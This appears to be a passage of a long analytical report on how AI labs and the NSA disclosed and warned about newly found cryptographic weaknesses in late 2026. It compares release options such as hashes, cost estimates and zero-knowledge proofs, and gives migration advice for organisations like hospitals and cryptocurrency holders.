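People still remember this when the NSA gives advice without reasons. Bernstein is now a prominent critic of the agency's preference for ML-KEM alone over hybrids, and he and others suspect that advice to drop a safety layer may serve its code-breakers. There is far less reason to suspect ML-KEM itself. Academics from several countries designed it, NIST chose it after years of open attacks, and it has nothing like the unexplained points in Dual_EC_DRBG. The labs' own assurance about the new standards is weaker evidence, because both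 labs consulted the government on what to say.

As the NSA has often done, the labs tell the public to abandon certain algorithms but keep the evidence secret themselves. So far they have no record of misleading anyone about cryptography. If a lab were found to have steered users toward a scheme it knew to be weak, people would trust its warnings as little as they trusted NIST's in 2014, and NIST needed a decade of open competitions to regain trust.

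### When one government hears first

Britain learned of the December discovery from the United States through classified channels, Whitehouse said. When reporters asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, and the NCSC issued its own notice in response to the US advisory.

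Second-hand notice has limits even for a close ally, because intelligence partners generally may not pass on each other's secrets without permission. British officials can know which algorithm is weak and still be unable to tell a British hospital. France, Germany and Japan use the same algorithms, and they may also have heard privately from Washington or may have had to rely on the public warning.

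Europeans already had reasons to worry about depending on American decisions. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, wrote in October that the brief shutoff of US models had increased Europe's appetite for its own AI. A secret cryptographic weakness is a harder problem because a foreign ministry does not notice when its messages become readable, whereas customers notice a shutoff at once and can complain.

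The size of the disadvantage depends on how fast each country moves. Suppose the US government could already run an attack on today's key exchange. High-value federal systems are due to finish replacing that key exchange by the end of 2030, while some British and European systems have until 2035. During those five years, the NSA could read messages sent over the British and European systems, while the most important American systems would already be safe. Friendly governments might accept that risk from the United States, but they would have to assume that Russia or China might find the same attack.

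Rival states get no private notice, and the NSA wants to keep them from getting the method at all. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the method and to test the labs' security, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of the affected algorithm. Chinese cryptographers can read the NSA's guidance and guess the algorithm as well as Valsorda can, and they already had good reason to try to break RSA and elliptic curves.

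A Chinese lab that made the same discovery would probably tell its own government first and might be forbidden to tell anyone abroad. Intelligence agencies in both countries could then have the same attack, each believing no one else had it, while people in both countries kept using the broken algorithm. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, worried that China's reporting rule might give the Chinese government early access to serious flaws. Requiring labs to show their results to the NSA first would give the US government the same advantage and make its objection to the Chinese rule hard to take seriously.

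A lab can reduce the inequality without spreading the attack by sending a short notice to the cybersecurity agencies of many countries on the same day. The notice would name the algorithm and give a rough estimate of the resources the attack requires. Because it would contain none of the method, it would probably not need an export licence, and the Japanese or French government could use it to plan its migration without waiting for the NSA's permission. The agencies would still have to trust the lab's estimate, unless the lab could prove it without revealing how the attack works.

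## Choosing how much detail to release

A lab can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. Google did this with a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026, for a quantum attack on elliptic curves. There are several other options between silence and full publication, which differ in what outsiders can check, what attackers learn and who gets credit.

| Form of release | What readers can check | What attackers learn | Who gets the credit |
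|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hash of the paper | Nothing until the lab reveals the paper, then only that the text existed on that date | Nothing, if the lab adds a random string before hashing | The lab, once it reveals the paper |
| Bare announcement | Who makes the claim and who vouches for it | That an attack exists, and roughly where to look | The lab, if people believe it |
| Cost estimate without the method | Whether the figure is plausible next to earlier ones | How large an improvement to aim for | The lab for the claim, but whoever publishes a method first may get the rest |
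| Zero-knowledge proof | That the lab holds something with the stated properties | The same target, and certainty that it is reachable | The lab for the result, with the same risk over the method |
| Delayed paper | Little at first, everything later | Little until the paper appears | The lab, unless somebody publishes first |
| Full paper with code | Everything | Everything | The lab |

Publishing a dated hash is the easiest option. Commenters on Aaronson's blog pointed out that scientists did much the same in the 1600s, when Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. A hash can settle who wrote something first, but not whether it is true. A lab could also mislead readers by posting hashes of ten contradictory papers and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right.

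Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings on 5 December without technical details. Outsiders can't check the mathematics, so they have to rely on the labs' reputations and on the American and British officials who vouched for the findings. It's also hard to say who deserves the credit, because the labs are withholding their exact discovery dates and neither can show that it was first. The labs wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing models, whereas ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credited the models.

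Discussing the lattice rumours in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, because weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes that rely on it. Someone who reads a bare announcement can't tell whether a scheme has been broken or only an assumption weakened. But the labs could hardly have waited longer, since the government had already announced their discoveries.

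An estimate of the computation an attack requires is more useful, because it helps defenders judge how far away the danger is. It still needs some support, because the figure can depend heavily on how one counts. Anthropic's two estimates for its attack on HAWK-512, 2^108 operations and about 2^81, differ by a factor of roughly 130 million. An estimate can also be dishonest. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the Google paper that came with the proof, warns that an unsupported figure can itself be an attack on a cryptocurrency, because the currency's value depends on public confidence.

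### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a public program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Anyone can confirm that the program ran and produced 5, but nobody can tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

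Google's secret was a circuit, which is a list of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. The proof worked roughly like this:

1. Google published a program that tests circuits. The program simulates a circuit on many inputs, checks each answer, and counts the operations and qubits. It stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count is over the stated limit.
2. Google ran the program on its secret circuit, using software that records every step of the computation.
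3. The software encoded this record so that a single false step would spoil a large part of it. Spot checks at places Google could not choose would then almost certainly expose a faked record.
4. The software compressed the result into a proof a few hundred bytes long that reveals nothing about the circuit beyond the program's public output.
5. Anyone can now check the proof against the public program. If it passes, Google must have had a circuit that passed the tests.

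Google also had to show that it hadn't picked easy tests. The program therefore derives its 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so changing the circuit changes the tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130, so Google could not realistically have kept trying bad circuits until one passed. The attack still works with a circuit that fails on 1% of inputs.

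This approach only works if an ordinary computer can run the test. Google's circuit does arithmetic that an ordinary computer can simulate, even though the full attack needs a quantum computer. Many other quantum algorithms can't be simulated this way. If an attack is practical to run on ordinary computers, solving a public challenge is simpler.

### Google's hidden circuits

In 2025, Craig Gidney lowered the estimate of the resources needed to break RSA, and around the same time he found the improvement behind Google's proof. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that the improvement cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves by a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met resistance. If a quantum computer arrives within a few years, which he considers possible but unlikely, some companies, especially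 hardware makers, may not replace their elliptic curves in time. The compromise was to publish the resource estimate and prove it, but keep the circuits secret.

Google announced a quantum attack on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures on 31 March 2026, after consulting the US government. One version needs 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key, if it had done half the computation in advance. Earlier estimates required nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

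They gave two reasons for publishing the resources an attack would need but not the circuits. A detailed design could help an attacker, but people who overestimate the resources needed will think they have plenty of time and delay their migration. They also noted that the usual rules of coordinated disclosure allow longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix.

The proof covers much less than the headline figures. It shows only that Google has a circuit for adding two points on the curve, which is the most computationally demanding step, and that the version with fewer gates uses at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The full attack performs this step 28 times, and a table lookup adds about 200,000 gates each time, so readers can calculate a total of 28 × 2.3 million, or about 64 million gates. This is within the 70 million that Google claimed. The half-million physical qubits and the nine minutes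 also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which no proof of this kind can verify.

The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the checking program, and on 17 April it published a forged proof that passed Google's original check. The proof appeared to beat Google on every measure, using 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google has since fixed the bugs, and its own result was unaffected, but without the fix nobody could have told the forged proof from a real advance.

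The proof therefore replaces trust in the scientists with trust in the software, as Trail of Bits pointed out. That can be an improvement when the software is public. Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had documented its program well, whereas outsiders cannot inspect a lab's unpublished reasoning.

Google's proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it. This is harmless while no such computer exists. But a lab claiming a general attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers would need a proof system based on something else, such as hash functions, because its attack might also let it forge a proof like Google's.

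The circuits stayed secret for two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published his own in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). According to Ivezic's essay *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Schrottenloher's circuits matched Google's qubit counts and used about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Four months before the announcement, Gidney's group had described a key technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, and Gidney had expected somebody to make the connection within the year.

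Google's announcement also attracted more people to the problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to find the circuit that needs the fewest resources for the same step, and Gidney calls the contest a direct result of Google's paper. By September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) had reported a repaired circuit from the contest that needs fewer resources than the limits Google had proved for its low-gate version. Long, Pender and colleagues caution that this isn't a strict improvement, because the two groups counted resources and tested their circuits differently.

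### The open paper published the same day

On 31 March a team from Caltech and the startup Oratomic published another quantum attack in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Google had shortened the program, while this team used qubits made of single atoms and reduced the number of physical qubits a machine needs to correct its own errors. They estimate that about 26,000 such qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in roughly ten days.

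By explaining their designs and assumptions openly, they let readers see that the ten days depend on an error-correction cycle of one millisecond, which they say may need further development. *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Jeff Thompson, who runs a competing quantum startup, as saying it is "very easy" to shrink the computer if one assumes better qubits. Critics could examine Google's hardware assumptions in the same way, but not its circuits.

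Before publishing, the Oratomic team briefed US officials and considered which parts of the work it could responsibly release. According to the Ivezic essay, the team decided that withholding the results would slow the whole field, while publishing credible figures would give researchers and governments something better than speculation to work from.

Their draft paper did leave out AI's role in the work, though the team promised a follow-up paper about it. AI had been essential, Ostrovsky reports, because the team's first algorithms performed about 1,000 times too badly to be useful. An open-source tool that uses language models, including Gemini and Claude, then tried thousands of ideas and greatly improved some of the most important ones. A lab can likewise publish an AI-found attack in full but leave out how it got the model to find it. Readers can then check the attack but can't easily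 use the same approach to look for others.

### Is a proof without a method worth publishing?

The most common complaint is that other researchers can't learn from a hidden circuit or improve it. Schrottenloher spent his time working out something Google already knew. But researchers can still use the resource estimates for a hidden circuit. Cain and her colleagues seem to have used Google's numbers for their ten-day estimate, since the circuits they cite match Google's figures for physical qubits and running time.

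Trail of Bits raised the related problem that a proof doesn't give defenders the technical details they would eventually get from ordinary coordinated disclosure. To address this, a lab could release the proof with a commitment to publish the details on a set date.

Gidney's objections are more damaging because he designed the circuits. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that he thinks this could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies can also learn from the announcement whom to threaten or bribe for the method. He concluded that the benefits of these proofs are negligible and that "we should just publish openly".

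The benefits were probably larger than that. Cloudflare brought its migration deadline forward to 2029 within a week of the two March papers, and one of its researchers, Bas Westerbaan, told Ostrovsky that the results were "a real shock". Nobody can say how much of this was due to Google's proof and how much to the open paper, but Google did publish a credible warning without releasing its circuits. It is much more doubtful that the secrecy itself achieved anything, because two months is very little when the machine that could run the attack may be years away.

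A third objection is that other labs will copy Google. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to publish in the same way. Creative Collaboration's *Quantum computers need vastly fewer resources than thought to break vital encryption* (2026) quotes Matthew Green, who thought Google's caution was alarmist because the attack needs a computer that doesn't exist. The article also called withholding the attack a complete turnaround from the 90-day deadlines that Google's own Project Zero had made famous. If a lab may withhold an attack that nobody can run, it is hard to think of an attack that it would have to publish.

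Ivezic expects something worse than imitation: lawyers and security officials may see the quick rediscovery as a reason to publish nothing, although Gidney took it as a reason to publish everything. A lab that stays silent would not give others the exact target figures or the series of earlier papers that Schrottenloher had.

Since March, labs have varied in how much detail they release. Anthropic published its quantum attack on lattices in full, as Gidney would have wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI then released less about the weaknesses in deployed cryptography than Google had, with no proof and no estimate of the resources an attack would need.

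### Why Anthropic released the lattice papers in full

Anthropic's lattice attack also needs a quantum computer, but an impractically large one. The company had two sound reasons to publish the papers: it had concluded that the method could not become a real-world threat, and, as Otto reported, it wanted outside researchers to be able to check the work.

A zero-knowledge proof would have been a poor choice here. If Anthropic had proved only that it held a much faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind used in ML-KEM, the claim would have been true but would have caused far more alarm than the paper did, because readers could not have worked out that the algorithm is useless at real key sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group needed the method to estimate the resources an attack would require. Publishing it also lets researchers improve the attack in public, where NIST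 can follow their work.

Google had more reason to be careful, because its attack was much closer to something a future machine could run. Still, Cain and her colleagues also made quantum attacks look closer and published their designs, and nothing suggests that this has harmed anyone.

### Earlier decisions to delay or publish

On 30 December 2008, a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens announced that it had forged a certificate authority with MD5. The researchers had given the forged certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it, and they withheld their improved method until 2009.

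Google delayed releasing its SHA-1 code for 90 days, but within days of the announcement on 23 February 2017, other programmers had used the two published files to make more pairs with matching fingerprints. A published demonstration can give others part of the capability even without the code.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published their attack on the candidate scheme SIKE without delay. They released it on 30 July 2022 with working code, which broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers accepted that SIKE was insecure and abandoned it.

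These cases suggest that the form of release should depend on how users can respond. The companies that signed certificates with MD5 could stop within hours, so a demonstration and a few months' delay worked well. SIKE protected hardly anyone, so its attackers could publish immediately. RSA and elliptic curves differ from both cases because they are widely used and slow to replace. The SHA-1 example suggests that a lab that wants to demonstrate an attack on either one should check carefully what somebody could build from the demonstration alone.

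### Errors that only outsiders find

Partial publication also makes mistakes harder to catch. Yilei Chen's 2024 lattice paper set out every step, which allowed Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick to find the error independently. If Chen had published only a hash or an estimate of the computing resources needed, the ten-day scare could have lasted for months or years.

Private reviewers help, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose each careful reader, working independently, has a 5% chance of spotting such an error in ten days. Twenty reviewers would then all miss it 36% of the time, while 200 almost never would. Adding reviewers also makes a leak more likely, so a lab that wants to keep its secret will tend to choose too few to be sure of the result.

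OpenAI's October release shows how easily errors get through. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the company withdrew the papers because of a sign error. They made up only 0.4% of the release, but that figure leaves out any errors found after the first day. The same error affected all three papers, and a lab that holds several secret results may likewise have built them all on one mistake.

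A false alarm is expensive if governments act on it, but false reassurance could be worse. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found are not an immediate threat to the public, a claim that depends on an estimate of the resources the attacks require. If the labs overlooked an easy way to improve the attacks, their reassurance would be false, and outsiders would have no chance to correct it.

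Google's approach catches some errors. A circuit that gave wrong answers would have failed the tests, so the proof checked the team's own work as well as informing the public. It would not have caught the error in Chen's paper, because an ordinary computer cannot simulate an algorithm like his at a useful size.

### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected Chen's faulty proof. Anyone can rerun the check if a lab publishes the proof file, but if the lab keeps the result secret, outsiders have only its word that the check succeeded.

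A lab could close this gap by running the proof checker inside a zero-knowledge system. The public would see the theorem and a guarantee that a valid proof exists, but not the proof. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built such a system, zkPi, in 2024. It could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's main library, and the proof of a major new attack would probably be much longer than most proofs in that library.

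Readers would still have to study the theorem carefully. Suppose it states that an algorithm factors any n-bit number in at most C × n^6 steps, for some constant C. The proof could be correct even if C were 2^500, which would make the algorithm unusable. The definitions might also describe a simplified version of the scheme that leaves out whatever protects the real one. The proof may also rest on additional assumptions, which the lab would have to publish too.

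Many attacks have no complete proof, and the number field sieve had none for decades. The best evidence for such an attack is a working program. A lab can run the program on smaller keys and measure how the running time grows, but it then has to extrapolate to the sizes people use. It could prove the small runs in zero knowledge, as Google did with its circuit, but the extrapolation would still require judgment.

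Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to produce some evidence of this kind for the weaknesses they reported in December. To publish it, they would have to name the algorithm and reveal roughly how much weaker it is, which they have so far refused to do. They could instead send the proof privately to the cybersecurity agencies of countries such as France or Japan. Those agencies could check it without seeing the method.

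## Warning users while the details are withheld

A national cybersecurity agency might be able to check a private proof, but a hospital or a small bank can't. Since 2 December, the people who know about the new weaknesses have been asking organisations like these to spend money and change working systems, but haven't shown them any evidence.

Users have reasons to hesitate. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and some of the companies backing its call stand to profit from it. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's shares rose more than 10% after the warning and Anthropic's more than 5%. The NSA has also changed its advice before. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls that the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Organisations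 that ignored this advice avoided a migration when the NSA told them ten years later not to spend much on it, because post-quantum algorithms were coming.

The informed companies' actions on their own systems are better evidence than their statements. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027. Companies rarely take on that much work for show. But a hospital can't tell from these schedules which of its own machines to worry about.

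### What a usable warning contains

Users who can't see the attack need to know which systems it weakens, how urgent the problem is, what to do, what is not affected, and when to expect more information. A warning can include all of this without revealing the method. People often leave out what is not affected, although users need this to know where they can safely move. A date for the next announcement helps an organisation decide whether to wait for it before signing a contract.

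Anthropic's 30 November announcement of its lattice papers did well by this standard. The company named ML-KEM and ML-DSA, said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, and advised people to keep using both. Its job was easier than the agencies' two days later because it was publishing the attack, so being vague would not have protected anyone.

### What the NSA told operators to do

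The NSA (2026) issued a press release on 2 December with a seven-page technical advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*. The agency wrote for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. This audience includes many private suppliers, but not the general public.

The advisory asks operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates. They should check particularly for anything outside the agency's approved lists. In the passage that Valsorda quotes, the examples are:

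- DSA, an old signature method
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521
- EdDSA, a family of elliptic-curve signatures
- outdated forms of Diffie–Hellman
- pairing-based cryptography, which some cryptocurrencies use

The second item covers P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that websites and browsers use most.

In this passage, the NSA asks only for a record, although Matishak and Martin describe it as telling operators to find and remove the algorithms. The NSA does ask for some removals elsewhere. Constantin (2026) writes in *Prince* that operators should move their servers to TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, and drop the weaker elliptic-curve options. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) adds that they should reissue certificates that rely on deprecated algorithms.

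The NSA never says that anyone has broken these algorithms. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that the agency usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so the absence of Ed25519, the most common form of EdDSA, doesn't show that it is weak.

As a stopgap, the NSA advises operators who are updating their certificates and can't yet use post-quantum signatures to use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for their roots. A root is the key at the top of a chain of certificates, which devices trust without further proof. In a footnote, the NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. This advice applies only to signatures. For key exchange, the NSA wants ML-KEM, because RSA wouldn't protect recorded traffic from a future quantum computer.

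The footnote is odd because the NSA makes an exception for 2,048-bit RSA but not for P-256, which NIST rates as stronger. NIST puts P-256 at 128 bits of security, the same as 3,072-bit RSA. Garrett offers two explanations. The NSA may know of old equipment that can't handle anything better than 2,048-bit RSA, but not of any that can handle P-256 but not P-384. Or P-256 may be weaker than people thought.

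The NSA had long preferred ML-KEM alone to hybrids, but the advisory tells operators who need a hybrid which internet specification to follow. This change went almost unnoticed outside the field. Valsorda takes the change to mean that the agency is in too much of a hurry to insist on its preference, since the most common hybrid is already widely used in browsers and servers. The concession should also reassure people who suspected that the NSA opposed hybrids to make spying easier.

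In March, Stern (2026) had already listed the algorithms the agency wants people to adopt, including the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and expected no major revisions. Some of the urgency may also come from a purchasing deadline. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, so the NSA would have had reason to remind its suppliers in December anyway.

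### What companies, Britain and browser makers added

Eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance a few hours later. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes their two-sentence statement in full. The companies "strongly support" moving to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and say they are helping organisations and governments to do so. They don't mention the discoveries. The statement is mainly useful inside companies, where an engineer can show the list of names to a finance director.

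Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, added to the confusion by advising people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The NSA was recommending one of each as a stopgap, so anyone who followed Prince's advice would have had no stopgap. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack didn't find very clear either.

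Britain's NCSC called for "urgent action" in its headline, but its chief executive, Richard Horne, distinguished between users. He wanted organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others, who should keep improving their general security. He also recommended immediate steps, such as adopting the agency's recommended TLS settings and asking cloud providers about their plans. Hurst points out that the agency was keeping to the timetable it published in 2025, under which the most important work should be finished by 1 January 2031. This was the most useful official warning for an ordinary organisation because its advice varied by type of user.

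The most specific warning came from Google's browser team. Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else* (Mattke, 2026). A 90-day certificate issued after 15 December will still be valid on that date, so authorities must replace these keys almost immediately. Chrome will still accept P-256 in a website's own certificate. A forger who broke a website's key could impersonate only the sites its certificate covers, whereas an authority's key can sign certificates for any site. Garrett reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256.

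Chrome's rule is also evidence about the withheld details. The browser will still trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, so Garrett infers that P-256 is probably now the weaker of the two. He also wonders whether P-256 is still stronger than 1,024-bit RSA, which Chrome rejects even in a website's own certificate. If so, breaking a P-256 key would cost more than the roughly $30 million estimated for a 1,024-bit RSA key. That is only a guess, since Google may be exempting websites' certificates because replacing them all by March would break too much of the web. But Valsorda's suspicion about 256-bit curves is more plausible than it was on 2 December, when Hurst could explain all the public evidence without assuming an attack.

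| Warning | Systems named as weak | How urgent | What to do | What it rules out | When more will come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice papers, 30 November | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in the long run | No practical danger | Keep using both | Any effect on today's systems | Method already published |
| Joint agency statement, 2 December | None | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade quickly | Nothing specific | No date |
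| NSA guidance, 2 December | None, but a list to check | Immediate | Detailed steps | Nothing explicitly | No date |
| Eight companies, 2 December | None | As soon as possible | Adopt NIST's standards | Nothing | No date |
| NCSC, 2 December | None | Depends on the organisation | TLS settings, questions for cloud providers | Nothing specific | No date |
| NIST, 3 December | None | Accelerate "aggressively" | Move high-risk systems first | Any loss of confidence in its post-quantum standards | New timetable "soon" |
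| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | None | No immediate threat to the public | Migrate | Any effect on the post-quantum standards | No date |
| Chrome's new rule | Authorities' P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 | Authorities change keys | Websites' own P-256 certificates, for now | Not needed |

The third column shows why readers were confused. All these people had good reasons for their advice, but someone who read two of the warnings could easily get opposite ideas of how fast to act. The problem in the last column is the easiest to fix. Labs that can't yet say when they will publish could still promise an update in March, even if it only says that nothing has changed. NIST did promise a new timetable, though Soghoian found that it hadn't linked its statement from its home page or news pages.

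### How the warning became "broken"

Tangermann's headline in Futurism claims that the NSA said AI labs "have broken major encryption protocols", and that the agency "tells everyone to drop compromised systems". The NSA wrote that the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptographic systems", which would also be true of an attack that removed only a few bits of security. It was addressing the operators and suppliers of national security systems rather than everyone, and it didn't name a protocol or call any system compromised.

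The article is more cautious than its headline. Tangermann notes that no AI company has publicly announced a way to break encryption such as RSA. But when the NSA said that the labs had engaged with the government "to responsibly disclose" their discoveries, he misread "responsibly" as a warning that disclosure was the labs' responsibility.

Other reports got the cause wrong. gHale (2026) opened *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* by telling readers that quantum computing had arrived and that this was why the NSA wanted them to hurry. The agency mentioned quantum computers only as an existing concern. Mattke complains that headlines merged the NSA's warning with Anthropic's lattice papers into one story, in which AI had broken post-quantum cryptography. That mistake could do harm, because a manager who believed it would put off installing ML-KEM, the step the agencies were asking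 for.

The NSA deserves some of the blame. It announced "a significant threat" without saying what was threatened, two days after a widely reported result about different cryptography. Saying that the warning did not concern the lattice papers would have prevented much of the confusion and revealed very little to an attacker. The labs said this on 5 December, after the headlines had been circulating for three days.

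### "Don't panic" and "move now"

Tangermann complained that the industry and the agencies were struggling to send a unified message. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) shows the difficulty. Its headline quotes Prince's warning, but the article first quotes the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Hurst replies that calm and urgency are compatible when the work takes years. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its cryptography, and criminals will be able to afford the attack in five. Nobody can break in today, so the hospital has no emergency. But if it waits two years before starting, it will finish a year too late.

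As an example of how slow such work can be, Hurst gives DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects the internet's address book from forgery. The White House told federal agencies to deploy it by December 2009, after they had had guidance and a pilot to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains that don't use it.

This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it leaves open how much disruption to accept. Soghoian fears something like the Y2K upgrades of the late 1990s without the years of planning and testing. He thinks a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline, and he cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption network changes can cause. A hospital that broke its own records system while rushing to stop a hypothetical eavesdropper would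 make its patients less safe.

The agencies could have combined the two halves of their message in one plain instruction, such as "don't interrupt any service this week, but have a plan and a budget by March." Horne came closest to doing this.

### Precaution for cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency owners had faced the same problem before any official warning. In October 2026, people argued over a precautionary "bunker mode" for wallets and how much inconvenience to accept to guard against an attack that nobody had demonstrated.

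The stakes are unusually high for these owners because someone who forges their signature can take their money, and no bank can reverse the payment. Garrett suspects that Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is weak too if the problem affects elliptic curves in general and not just P-256.

Bitcoin owners can get some protection by choosing where they keep their coins. Many addresses are only a hash of the public key, and the key becomes visible when the owner first spends from the address. Until then, someone with an attack on elliptic curves has no public key to work on. A cautious owner can therefore move savings to a fresh address of this kind and not spend from it. Some other types of address reveal the public key from the start.

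There is a good case against going much further on the strength of a rumour. Coins are not much use as money if their owner is afraid to spend them. Some people who move their savings in a hurry will also lose them by mistyping an address, mislaying a key or trusting a fraudster who offers a fake emergency upgrade, even if the attack never comes. Moving large long-term savings once, slowly and after a small test payment, is little trouble and helps if the worst rumours are true. Freezing everyday spending is very disruptive and would make sense only with evidence that somebody can run the attack.

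### What a hospital network could do

Suppose a network of five US hospitals reads only what is public. It has a patient portal, a records system in the cloud, remote access for doctors, and 4,000 infusion pumps and monitors that check their software updates against keys set at the factory. The security team is small. A sensible order of work would be:

1. **List the connections that carry patient records outside the buildings, and the keys that protect them.** A full inventory could take a year, so the team should start here. It should replace any 1,024-bit RSA keys at once, since the attack on those is public.
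2. **Turn on hybrid key exchange for those connections.** Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so this shouldn't wait. The team should test a few connections first, in case an old firewall blocks the longer opening message.
3. **Write to every supplier.** gHale quotes Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs, who advises asking each vendor in writing for its post-quantum plans and treating the lack of a plan as an answer. The cloud provider should come first, since it can protect the whole records system with one change.
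4. **Change the purchasing rules.** Hurst suggests asking a vendor to show how its device would change the algorithm that checks its software. If the answer is to replace the circuit board, the hospital can still buy something else. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes a list from CISA of the product types for which post-quantum versions are already widely available.
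5. **Wall off devices that can't change.** The pumps should sit on a separate network that accepts updates from only one closely watched server. This also helps against ransomware, which is a much likelier cause of trouble next year than a broken curve.
6. **Practise replacing certificates.** The team should be able to reissue all of its internal certificates within a day or two. If it needs a new root before its systems support ML-DSA, it can follow the NSA and use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA.

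Most of these steps are useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, so the team can take them without knowing the withheld details. The others depend on guessing what those details are.

| Step | If 256-bit curves are weak | If RSA is weak | If neither is weak in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid key exchange | Protects new traffic | Protects new traffic | Still needed against quantum computers |
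| Fast certificate replacement | Shortens the danger | Shortens the danger | Saves routine work |
| A separate network for old devices | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Helps against ordinary attacks |
| Moving certificates from P-256 to RSA | Helps | Makes things worse | Wasted effort |
| Replacing all the pumps early | Depends on the cost of an attack | Depends on the cost of an attack | Mostly wasted money |

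The hospital can't make the last decision from public information alone. Suppose new pumps cost $2,000 each, or $8 million in all, and forging the manufacturer's signature once would let an attacker control every pump. If the forgery costs $10,000, a ransomware gang hoping for a million-dollar payment would pay for it, and the hospital should start replacing pumps now. If it costs $30 million, no gang would pay for it, and the hospital can wait until the pumps wear out. The British official who expected that criminals wouldn't get the attack gave the hospital a reason to wait, but he didn't say for how long.

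Garrett has the same difficulty with TPMs, the security chips that hold a computer's identity key. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. He estimates that physically extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on an ordinary disk. He can't tell which to choose without knowing how much breaking P-256 costs.

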